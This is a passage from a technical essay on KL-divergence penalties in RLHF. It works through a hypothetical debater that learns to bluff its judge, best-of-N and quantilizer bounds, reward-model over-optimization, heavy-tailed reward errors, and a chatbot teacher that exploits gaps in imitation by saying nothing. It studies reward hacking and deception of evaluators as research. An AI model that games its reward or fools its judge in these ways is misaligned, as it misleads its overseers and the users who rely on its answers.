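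| β | Odds of bluffing multiplied by | Bluffing under the target | KL (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.2% | 0.004 | 60.1% |
| 0.05 | 403 | 3.9% | 0.19 | 61.2% |
| 0.04 | 1,808 | 15% | 0.98 | 64.6% |
| 0.03 | 22,026 | 69% | 5.7 | 80.6% |
| 0.02 | 3.3 million | 99.7% | 9.2 | 89.9% |

As β falls from 0.1 to 0.03, the main influence on how the debater plays shifts from the reference policy to the judge's preference. Most of the change happens in a narrow range, and bluffing passes 50% at β = 0.033. A developer who lowers β from 0.1 to 0.05 would see the win rate rise by one percentage point and might conclude that a further reduction is safe.

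Making the bluff rarer helps less than one might expect, because bluffing reaches 50% when 0.3/β equals the logarithm of the initial odds against it. If the bluff starts at one in a million instead of one in ten thousand, it reaches 50% at β = 0.022 instead of 0.033. At β = 0.02, it reaches 77%.

These figures describe the optimum, but training can reinforce the bluff only after sampling it. A batch of 1,000 debates contains at least one such bluff about 10% of the time, so a run of several hundred batches will almost certainly sample one. The algorithm may or may not then build on a few isolated wins. For much rarer strategies, the limited number of samples may protect honest play more than the KL penalty does.

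The example also departs from a well-known relation between reward and KL divergence. The previous section mentioned experiments in which average reward rose with the square root of the divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit of this form for a model in which each possible response has an independent reward from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any positive number t, a policy that moves K nats from a reference policy chosen without regard to reward can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2. The value of t that makes this limit tightest is √(2K)/σ, which gives

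gain ≤ σ√(2K).

The first nat can therefore raise the reward by up to 1.4 standard deviations, while the tenth adds less than 0.25 standard deviations to the limit.

Win rates aren't normally distributed when the reference policy rarely produces the bluff. In the example, their standard deviation across the reference policy's outputs is only 0.3 percentage points, because nearly all of the outputs win 60% of the time. The normal model would therefore limit the gain from 5.7 nats to about one percentage point, but the target distribution gains more than 20. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, add a second term, proportional to K, that depends partly on how skewed the scores are, but they test their forecasts only up to 0.1 nats, and this bluff becomes common only after several nats. Extrapolating from early training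 is also risky, because the reward per nat at the start depends on common outputs, and the largest gains may come from rare ones.

### What the KL cost leaves out

The more often the reference policy already writes a dishonest text, the fewer nats of KL divergence are needed to make that text common. Suppose the reference policy gives a particular wrong answer one time in five and defends it fluently. Conditioning the policy on that answer, so that it always gives it, takes log 5, or 1.6 nats. If the other four answers in five are correct and the penalty coefficient β is 0.03, the wrong answer becomes as common as the correct one once it wins 4.2 percentage points more often. A bluff that the reference policy writes one time in 10,000 needs an advantage of 28 points to become as common as honest play at the same β.

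An honest argument can require a large KL divergence for the same reason. If the reference policy writes a correct but unfamiliar proof once in 10,000 attempts, a policy that always writes it has a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from the reference. For the proof to become as common as the familiar wrong answer, it must win 23 percentage points more often than that answer at β = 0.03 and 76 points more often at β = 0.1. If the wrong answer wins 30% of the time, no proof can do that at β = 0.1, since it would have to win 106% of the time.

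A large divergence is also weak evidence of a change in strategy. A debater that adopts an odd format or a much longer style may add many nats to the KL_in and KL_out terms while arguing as honestly as before. A small divergence limits how likely a rare strategy can become, by the bound above, but it gives little information about common ones.

In a long episode, a change of strategy may add much to the KL divergence only once. After a debater commits to a false claim, the reference policy, given the same transcript, may also keep defending it. The later statements then add almost nothing to the divergence. The section on the chatbot teacher returns to this effect.

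### Best-of-N: a limit on each output

A KL budget limits an average, so a policy can stay within it while making one rare strategy much more likely. Best-of-N sampling limits the increase for every output. It draws N outputs from the reference policy and keeps the highest-scoring one, without training the model. An output can't be chosen unless it is drawn, so its probability of being chosen is at most N times its probability in one draw. The same limit applies to strategies, so best-of-10 can raise the one-in-10,000 bluff to at most 0.1%, however highly the judge scores it.

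Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact distribution when no two outputs have the same score. The probability of choosing y is

F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N,

where F(y) is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. Only the ranking of the scores enters. If the scores are exact win rates, a bluff that wins 61% of the time against 60% for honest play gets the same boost as one that wins 90%. Under the target distribution at β = 0.03, the smaller advantage would multiply the odds of bluffing by only 1.4.

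The KL divergence of best-of-N also follows from the ranking. Let u be the fraction of the reference policy's outputs that score below a given output. If each single output is very improbable, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. The best of N draws has density N·u^(N−1), which is also the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. The average of log u under best-of-N is −1/N, so the divergence is

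log N + (N−1) · (−1/N) = log N − (N−1)/N.

This is 1.4 nats at N = 10, 3.6 at N = 100 and 5.9 at N = 1,000.

With the same KL budget of 1.4 nats, the invented debater would bluff 21% of the time under the target distribution, about two hundred times as often as it could at most under best-of-10. Two methods with equal KL budgets can therefore raise a rare strategy by very different amounts.

The limit gives little protection against common errors. If the judge scores the wrong answer from the earlier example above the correct one, best-of-10 chooses the wrong answer unless all ten draws are correct, so its probability rises from 20% to 89%. There is also no limit on how far best-of-N can reduce an output's probability. At N = 10, the lower-scoring half of the reference policy's outputs has a combined probability of only 1 in 1,024. The divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π₀, π), reflects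 this reduction. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds that divergence by N − 1 − log N, or 6.7 nats for best-of-10.

Beirami and colleagues prove that log N − (N−1)/N, which researchers long treated as the exact divergence for best-of-N, is only an upper bound. Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-N picks the worse one only if all N draws produce it, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

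The formula is accurate when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the draws. If no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N−1)δ. Long debate speeches will often satisfy this condition, but short factual answers may not. Beirami and colleagues found that the formula was noticeably too high for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", even at N = 20. Published comparisons that use the formula therefore tend to understate how much reward best-of-N gains per nat.

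In another of their examples, the best of five possible outputs has a probability of 0.0001, and the other four are equally likely. The divergence levels off early, near 1.4 nats, because best-of-N settles on the second-best output. It starts rising again only when N approaches 10,000 and the best output begins to appear among the draws. If that output were a way of fooling the judge, tests at N = 100 would find it 1% of the time, and the policy would otherwise seem to have stopped changing.

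### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper on quantilizers proposed building such a limit into an agent's decision rule. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor was a research fellow, described the idea in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction f of a base distribution, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. With f = 0.1, every action in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely, and all other actions get zero probability.

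An f-quantilizer makes no action more than 1/f times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so its expected harm is at most 1/f times that of the base distribution, for any harm that can't be negative. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most ten times the expected harm, even if its designer never identified the harm or left it out of the utility function. By the same argument, best-of-N does at most N times the expected harm. Among policies that keep to a given limit on harm, the quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility.

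A KL penalty gives a much weaker guarantee of this kind. For rewards between 0 and 1, the limit from the previous section is exp(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Keeping the limit to a factor of ten would require a β of at least about 0.43.

A quantilizer is also an exact case of conditioning, since it is the base distribution conditioned on the action ranking in the top fraction f. The essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests building one by sampling from a conditioned generative model. With a language model, one can sample until an output reaches a score threshold set at the top fraction f. Beirami and colleagues show that this takes 1/f draws on average and that the resulting output distribution has a KL divergence of log(1/f) from the base distribution, which is 2.3 nats at f = 0.1.

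Best-of-10 and a 0.1-quantilizer can each raise an output's probability by at most a factor of ten. The quantilizer applies the full factor to everything in the top tenth, while best-of-10 applies it only at the very top. The quantilizer's output outscores a fresh draw from the reference policy 95% of the time, compared with 91% for best-of-10. However, best-of-N does better per nat. A quantilizer limited to the 1.4 nats that best-of-10 uses would outscore a fresh draw only 88% of the time.

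A 0.1-quantilizer can make an error at most ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution. That limit gives no protection if the error's base probability is 20%, since the quantilizer could then make it every time. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. Repetition matters for debate because applying a 0.1-quantilizer separately to each of six statements can make a particular sequence of statements a million times as likely. To keep the limit at tenfold, a developer would have to apply the quantilizer to whole debates.

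Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers cases where the measured reward leaves out part of what the designer wants. If the missing part can lower the true reward without limit but raise it only by a bounded amount, quantilization has the best guarantee. If it can also raise the true reward without limit, only imitation of the demonstrations has any guarantee, because an agent that gives up ordinary actions might lose large benefits that nobody measured.

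Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. One rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the agent trained to maximize that reward leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers were networks trained to imitate the top-scoring human demonstrations. They outperformed the reward maximizers on all three tasks, but one clearly beat a network trained on all the demonstrations only on the hopping task. They did somewhat worse than that network on the pinball task, the only task that met the guarantee's conditions. The networks only approximate a true quantilizer, so the results show the practical value of selecting good demonstrations more than they test the theorem.

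### When best-of-N matches the target distribution

Best-of-N would be a convenient way to sample what a KL-penalized debater should converge to, and the section on best-of-N debates describes experiments that use it to optimize debaters. For a single output with no tied scores, best-of-N multiplies the probability density by N·u^(N−1), while the target distribution multiplies it by exp(r/β)/Z. The two agree everywhere only if

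r = b + β(N−1) log u,

where b is the highest possible reward. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Rewards must have a maximum and become exponentially rarer the further they fall below it. There is no general reason for a judge's scores to follow that pattern.

The result is different when outputs can tie. If each output either wins or loses and best-of-N breaks ties at random, it raises the share of winning outputs and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The target distribution does the same, so the two match for some β, but this β depends on the prompt. At N = 10, β is 0.35 for a prompt on which the reference policy succeeds 10% of the time and 0.14 for one on which it succeeds half the time. A fixed N therefore corresponds to a weaker KL penalty on the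 easier prompt.

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result for long outputs in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*. They assume that the model chooses each token independently and that the reward adds up over tokens. As outputs grow longer, best-of-N with N = exp(K), where K is the KL budget, gets nearly the same reward as the best policy within the budget. They also prove that any policy within the budget that gets close to the best possible reward must be close to the optimal policy in KL divergence. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to models in which each token depends on a limited number of earlier ones. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) lists bounded rewards among the conditions for such results.

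These theorems do little to rule out large differences between the two policies on rare strategies. Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that the divergence between the policies, divided by output length, approaches zero. But over 1,000 tokens, a gap of 0.005 nats per token adds up to 5 nats, enough to raise a one-in-10,000 bluff to about 60%. The theorems also assume an additive reward, which excludes cases where a single decision to bluff determines the result. For the hypothetical debater, a budget of 5.7 nats gives N = 300. Best-of-300 bluffs at most 3% of the time, while the target distribution with the same budget bluffs 69% of the time.

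Some purposes don't require matching the target distribution. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that among methods that only sample from the reference policy and score the results, best-of-N is close to optimal for win rate but not for expected reward. The paper defines win rate as the chance of outscoring a competing output, which includes a win-or-lose reward as a special case.

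A softer selection rule does approach the target distribution. Instead of always keeping the best of N outputs, one can choose among them with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). As N grows, the results converge to the target distribution, and the known bounds on the error shrink in proportion to 1/N. Liu, Wan and Gündüz (2026), in *ExpBoN*, converge faster by adding random noise from an exponential distribution to each r/β and keeping the output with the highest sum. They prove that the result is a mixture: with probability 1 − ρ^N it is an exact sample from the target distribution, and otherwise it comes from some other distribution. Here

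ρ = 1 − E[exp((r − r_max)/β)],

with the average taken over the reference policy. In an example with three possible outputs, they get ρ = 0.75, so ten draws give the exact target about 95% of the time.

Rare strategies make ρ much larger. For the invented debater at β = 0.03, ρ is 0.99985, and reaching the same 95% would take about 20,600 draws per debate. Any method that picks from N samples can make a strategy at most N times as likely as the reference policy does, but this target distribution makes the bluff almost 6,900 times as likely. With ten or a hundred samples, a developer would therefore see a debater that almost never bluffs, although reinforcement learning that reached the optimum at the same β would produce one that bluffs in most debates.

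## Optimizing against a learned reward model: true quality rises, then falls

For the invented debater, we knew how often each strategy wins and which strategy is honest. In real training, a developer sees the reward but rarely the quality it should track, and collecting enough human judgments to measure that quality is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges.

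### Gold and proxy rewards

Gao and colleagues defined the true quality of an answer as its score from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. The researchers held back a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a smaller model's score, the proxy reward, and tracked the gold score of the policy's answers. The policies started as GPT-3 models with 1.2 or 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations, and the researchers measured KL divergence from these fine-tuned models.

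One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 sampling selected "A sponge". Best-of-100 selected a sentence about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. Best-of-30,000 selected a sentence about potholes, which the gold model wrongly scored at 0.55, above the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup can't capture such differences between the gold scores and what people actually want.

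### The two curves

The pattern is much smoother when averaged over many prompts. The gold score rises, levels off and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising roughly in proportion to √KL. With d = √KL, Gao and colleagues fitted these formulas to the gold score's gain over the starting policy:

best-of-N: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how strongly over-optimization reduces it. For best-of-N, quality peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain is gone at four times the peak's KL. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain is gone at 7.4 times the peak's KL. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right for very small divergences.

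Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-N up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the results well. Larger proxies had a smaller coefficient b, so quality fell more slowly. Under reinforcement learning, the coefficient a barely changed with proxy size. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

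Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N to reach the same gold score. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the two looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning peaked at a somewhat higher gold score. A developer who finds that best-of-N starts to lower the gold score at 5 nats of KL therefore can't use 5 nats as the limit for reinforcement learning.

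The 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than the smaller policy and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Gao and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian reading could explain this, since a larger model is a better prior while the evidence from the reward model stays the same. Hubinger and colleagues agree that the conditioning view predicts this result, but they think other accounts of training might predict it too.

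### Why quality falls

Random noise in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Among outputs with a given proxy score, the average gold score then rises with the proxy score at the rate

Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(noise)].

If the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward, so gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the observed fall mainly to the proxy failing on unfamiliar outputs. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

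Fresh comparisons, collected as the policy moves, should therefore help. If a developer splits the same total distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new proxy before each round, the reinforcement learning formula gives

R(d) = d · (a − b·log d + b·log k).

The extra gain is b·d·log k. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances are additive. Gao and colleagues left the calculation for others to test.

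### What an explicit KL penalty added

Gao and colleagues used no explicit KL penalty in nearly all their reinforcement learning runs. In one experiment, they varied the penalty coefficient β, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL, runs with a penalty reached higher proxy scores than runs without one, but not higher gold scores. A larger β only made the gold score settle earlier, so the penalty affected quality much as stopping the run early would.

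The derivation of the target distribution suggests why the proxy score rose. No policy with the same KL can have a higher average proxy reward than the target distribution, so a higher proxy score at equal KL means the policy used its KL more efficiently. But all of the additional proxy reward was error, so in this experiment, coming closer to the correct Bayesian update on the proxy did not improve the answers.

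Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to their training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, which slows the policy's drift from the starting model. Because of this experiment, Hubinger and colleagues suspect that stopping early works about as well as an explicit penalty. They add that the difference in proxy reward shows the penalty leads to a different policy, which might generalize differently.

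Later sources disagree about this finding. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that a higher penalty reduces over-optimization at a given KL, though training may take more steps. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is closer to the 2022 result. In its tests with a 1-billion-parameter model on summarization, larger penalties kept the policy at a lower KL but reduced exploration. The highest gold score came from a method that suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable. The paper attributes this to the fact that a KL penalty controls how far the policy moves but not in which direction.

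*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that the choice of reference policy also matters. The researchers periodically replaced the reference policy with the current policy, so the second round measured KL from the result of the first. They compared this with keeping the original reference and lowering the KL coefficient from β to β/i in round i. If every round reached its optimum, both procedures would have the same target distribution, because the evidence from successive rounds adds up. Lowering β worked better than keeping it fixed, and resetting the reference worked best, so the target distribution alone doesn't determine how good a trained policy will be. According to the paper, resetting works better because it keeps the policy near a region where the reward model has already proved reliable.

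### Later tests of the curves

True quality also rises and then falls in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. It measured quality by GPT-4's preferences, and the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not stop over-optimization.

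Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of comparison data. Aouad and colleagues have since proposed one. With M comparisons, they prove, the σ√(2K) limit from the previous section tightens to

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of gold reward and p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger KL budget can't raise the limit. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats.

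They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-N reached grew in line with √(log M), though log M fitted the smallest proxy's results almost as well. The same pattern appeared when they approximated the target distribution directly by reweighting 8,192 samples per prompt. The limit therefore comes from the reward model and would remain even if training reached the target distribution exactly.

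The theory explains the plateau in quality better than the fall. Aouad and colleagues show that the limit is attainable using a construction in which the proxy is the best estimate that the comparisons allow, and optimizing such a proxy doesn't reduce average gold reward. They also didn't test human preferences or policies trained by reinforcement learning.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a small KL budget is not always safe, although Gao and colleagues' experiments, in which quality fell as KL grew, suggest that it is. The paper writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. The result depends on how quickly very large values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t.

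Suppose that under the reference policy the reward model's error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion outputs and average 15,000. A policy that produces them once in a thousand outputs, and otherwise matches the reference policy, gains 15 points of average reward with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs gains the same 15 points with 0.0003 nats. Almost all its answers are the same as before, so their average true value barely changes. By pushing further into the tail, a policy can gain any amount of proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

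The same gain requires more KL divergence when the errors have light tails. If errors exceeded x with probability e^(−x), a gain of 15 points would take at least 12 nats. If they followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, it would take more than 112 nats.

The Bayesian formula also fails for a heavy-tailed reward, because the constant Z is infinite at every β, so training has no target distribution to converge to. Real outputs have a maximum length, which makes Z finite, but a few extreme outputs may still account for almost all of it.

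Conditioning on a high score doesn't avoid the problem. Kwa and colleagues consider an error that is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does. As the required score rises, the average true value of the outputs that reach it returns to the reference policy's average, because a very high score is then evidence of a very large error. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, reducing β toward zero raises the average true value without limit.

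Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out which case applies in practice. One, built on Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters, scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The other, Starling with 7 billion parameters, scored random sequences and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored about 2.2, against a typical 0.3, but Llama was so unlikely to write it that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02. Other sequences may score much higher, since they couldn't search every one.

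These light tails don't explain the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, since light-tailed errors shouldn't cause one if they are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in those experiments depended on quality. For example, if a reward model makes larger errors on mediocre answers than on excellent ones, the highest scores go mostly to mediocre answers. A normal-looking distribution of scores is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is safe to optimize.

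### When the reward is a judge's win probability

A debater's chance of winning lies between 0 and 1, so it can't have a heavy tail. Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 to √(K/2) when the KL divergence is K nats. At 0.02 nats, neither the win rate nor the share of honest debates can change by more than 10 percentage points. At 2 nats, the limit reaches 100 points and no longer constrains either one.

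Ordinary over-optimization can still happen. The invented debater ended up bluffing in most of its debates, even though no reward was extreme, because the judge's errors depended on the debater's strategy.

A policy can exploit even a bounded reward with only a small KL penalty. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyzes training in which a model earns reward when its final answer matches the majority of its own attempts. Changing the answer adds to the penalty over far fewer tokens than changing the reasoning does. If the reference policy already gives the majority answer 40% of the time, always giving it requires a KL divergence of 0.92 nats, however long the reasoning is. Debaters might find similar shortcuts if a judge's verdict depends heavily on a few words.

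Developers can also make an unbounded reward model more like a judge by bounding its scores. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) passes the difference between an output's score and a reference answer's score through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the output to the reference answer. If two outputs have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, their raw scores differ by 2.3 points but their shaped rewards differ by only 0.009, so training provides almost no incentive to move from the first output to the second.

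Kwa and colleagues caution that limiting a reward can introduce new errors. A trading program with capped rewards has no reason to avoid enormous losses. Similarly, a judge who only picks winners gives a debater the same reward for winning with a trivial falsehood as with a dangerous one.

### Penalties that punish rare outputs more

Where KL divergence uses the logarithm of the probability ratio, the χ² (chi-squared) divergence uses the ratio itself:

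χ²(π, π₀) = E[π(y)/π₀(y) − 1],

averaged over the trained policy's outputs. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy that produced one-in-a-trillion errors once in a thousand outputs had a KL of 0.02 nats, but its χ² divergence is about a million. More generally, no average can change by more than its standard deviation under the reference policy times √χ². A gain of 15 points in that example therefore requires a χ² divergence of at least 300.

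The difference is also large for the debater's one-in-10,000 bluff. At best-of-10's KL divergence of 1.4 nats, the bluff had a probability of 21% under the target distribution. At best-of-10's χ² divergence of 4.3, no policy can bluff more than about 2% of the time. Like a KL limit, a χ² limit does little to stop common errors from becoming more frequent, since raising a wrong answer from 20% to 100% takes a χ² divergence of only 4.

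Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use χ² to guarantee a minimum true reward. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r under the reference policy. With both gains measured in standard deviations under that policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

For a correlation of 0.9, a χ² divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.63. Lowering the correlation to 0.5 reduces this bound to 0.27. A developer would have to estimate the correlation from outputs whose true quality is known.

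For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend measuring the divergence between occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there, rather than between action distributions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy rewarded saving money on insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy in its individual actions but left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The two measures of divergence are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one answer, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for models that hold long conversations or use tools.

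They tested penalties in five environments. In the language-model task, a large reward model again stood in for true quality. For three of the environments, the table gives the median true reward across five runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Glucose (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
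| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL between actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² between actions | −1.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL between occupancy measures | −1.25 | −48.9 | same as for actions |
| χ² between occupancy measures | −1.15 | −47.6 | same as for actions |

Using a penalty at all mattered far more than which penalty was used. In the glucose task, a penalty on individual actions couldn't improve on the reference policy, while both occupancy penalties improved on it by about a third. The advantage of χ² over KL was smaller and less consistent. It was 0.13 in the language-model task, where KL results varied by about 0.27 between runs, and in a pandemic simulation a KL penalty gave the best result. χ² worked over a wider range of coefficients, which matters because a developer who can't measure true reward can't pick the best one.

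Other theoretical work supports χ² more strongly than these experiments do. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), which adapts the theory to robots that plan their movements, credits Huang and colleagues with proving that χ² penalties give guarantees that KL penalties can't. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* studies Rényi divergences, a family that includes log(1 + χ²), and proves that capping such a divergence keeps the reward gain finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In its experiments, these penalties also kept proxy and gold rewards in closer agreement than KL did.

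### Pessimistic reward models

All these penalties leave the flawed reward unchanged. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" for this reason and argues for improving the reward first.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do this by training the reward model against an opponent, best-of-64 sampling, which at each step finds the answers that the current reward model rates most highly. The reward model is then trained to lower the scores of those answers relative to ordinary ones, while still predicting the human comparisons in its training data. An unusual answer can therefore keep a high score only if the comparisons support it.

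Xu and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter policies to summarize posts, with and without a KL penalty. A larger language model judged how often the policies' summaries beat human-written ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

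A large KL doesn't necessarily mean poor quality, contrary to the impression from 2022. Summaries from the policy at 114 nats were as good as those from a policy that stayed within 10 nats, even though at 114 nats the reference policy puts almost no limit on which strategies can become common. They were hardly better, though, so the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty did about as well on this task. A method based on χ² reached 39.2%.

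Related results also suggest that the kinds of outputs a policy shifts toward matter more than how far it shifts. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) keeps the policy to outputs similar to the reward model's training data. Gold reward kept improving at KL divergences where policies with an ordinary KL penalty had already begun to deteriorate.

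Combining several reward models is another common remedy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested it in Gao and colleagues' gold-and-proxy setup. But agreement among reward models isn't always enough. In the summarization tests of *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a policy trained on an ensemble of three won only about 6% of comparisons, while the method that suppresses unreliable updates won 60%.

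Xu and colleagues' guarantee for pessimistic training holds only if the comparisons cover good policies and the model can represent the true reward. New comparisons can fill gaps in coverage. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a policy on a hand-written reward. They then collect preferences between that policy's behavior and a reference policy's, and learn a correction that mainly lowers rewards that were too high. On simulated control tasks, this took far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch, and the reference policy didn't have to be good. The equivalent for debate would be for people to recheck the debates that a trained debater wins and correct the judge where it chose the wrong side.

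## A chatbot teacher that learned to say nothing within its KL budget

A KL penalty keeps a policy close to its reference policy. But developers often place their trust in the people whose writing the reference policy imitates, and the imitation is imperfect. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that an optimizer can exploit the differences between the reference policy and those people. In their experiment, a chatbot played a teacher and earned reward when its student's replies sounded positive. It had a budget of 10 or 20 nats of KL divergence per conversation, and it used most of that budget to stop talking.

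### Close to the imitator, far from the people

Their simplest example uses two coins. Suppose a trusted coin never lands heads, and an imitation of it lands heads 1% of the time. The trusted coin's KL divergence from the imitation is log(1/0.99), or 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A policy that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the trusted coin, because the policy sometimes lands heads and the trusted coin never does. A policy optimized for heads could land heads half the time with a divergence of only 1.6 nats from the imitation.

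Pretraining reduces KL(people, model), which averages over texts that people wrote. A model therefore incurs a large loss if it nearly rules out something people do write, but only a small loss if it gives a small probability to something they never write. The penalty in reinforcement learning then limits KL(policy, model). Limiting these two divergences does not limit KL(policy, people), which is the one a cautious developer would want to control. In the Bayesian reading, the prior is the pretrained model, including its mistakes in imitating people.

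### Why an imitator leaves room for acts nobody performed

Cohen and colleagues study an imitator that reasons without mistakes. It starts with many hypotheses about the demonstrator's behavior, gives more weight to those that predicted past actions well, and predicts the next action by averaging over all of them. In familiar situations, the hypotheses with the most weight mostly agree. In a new situation they may disagree, because the past actions don't show which is right. The imitator must then give some probability to acts the demonstrator would never perform, because it can't rule them out.

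The probability of an act depends on the prior. The paper uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of prediction in which the hypotheses are all possible computer programs and a program of n bits has a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ. "Behave normally until the first power cut, then say nothing" therefore gets far more weight than "behave normally until the first power cut, then recite these 500 random digits", which requires a longer program.

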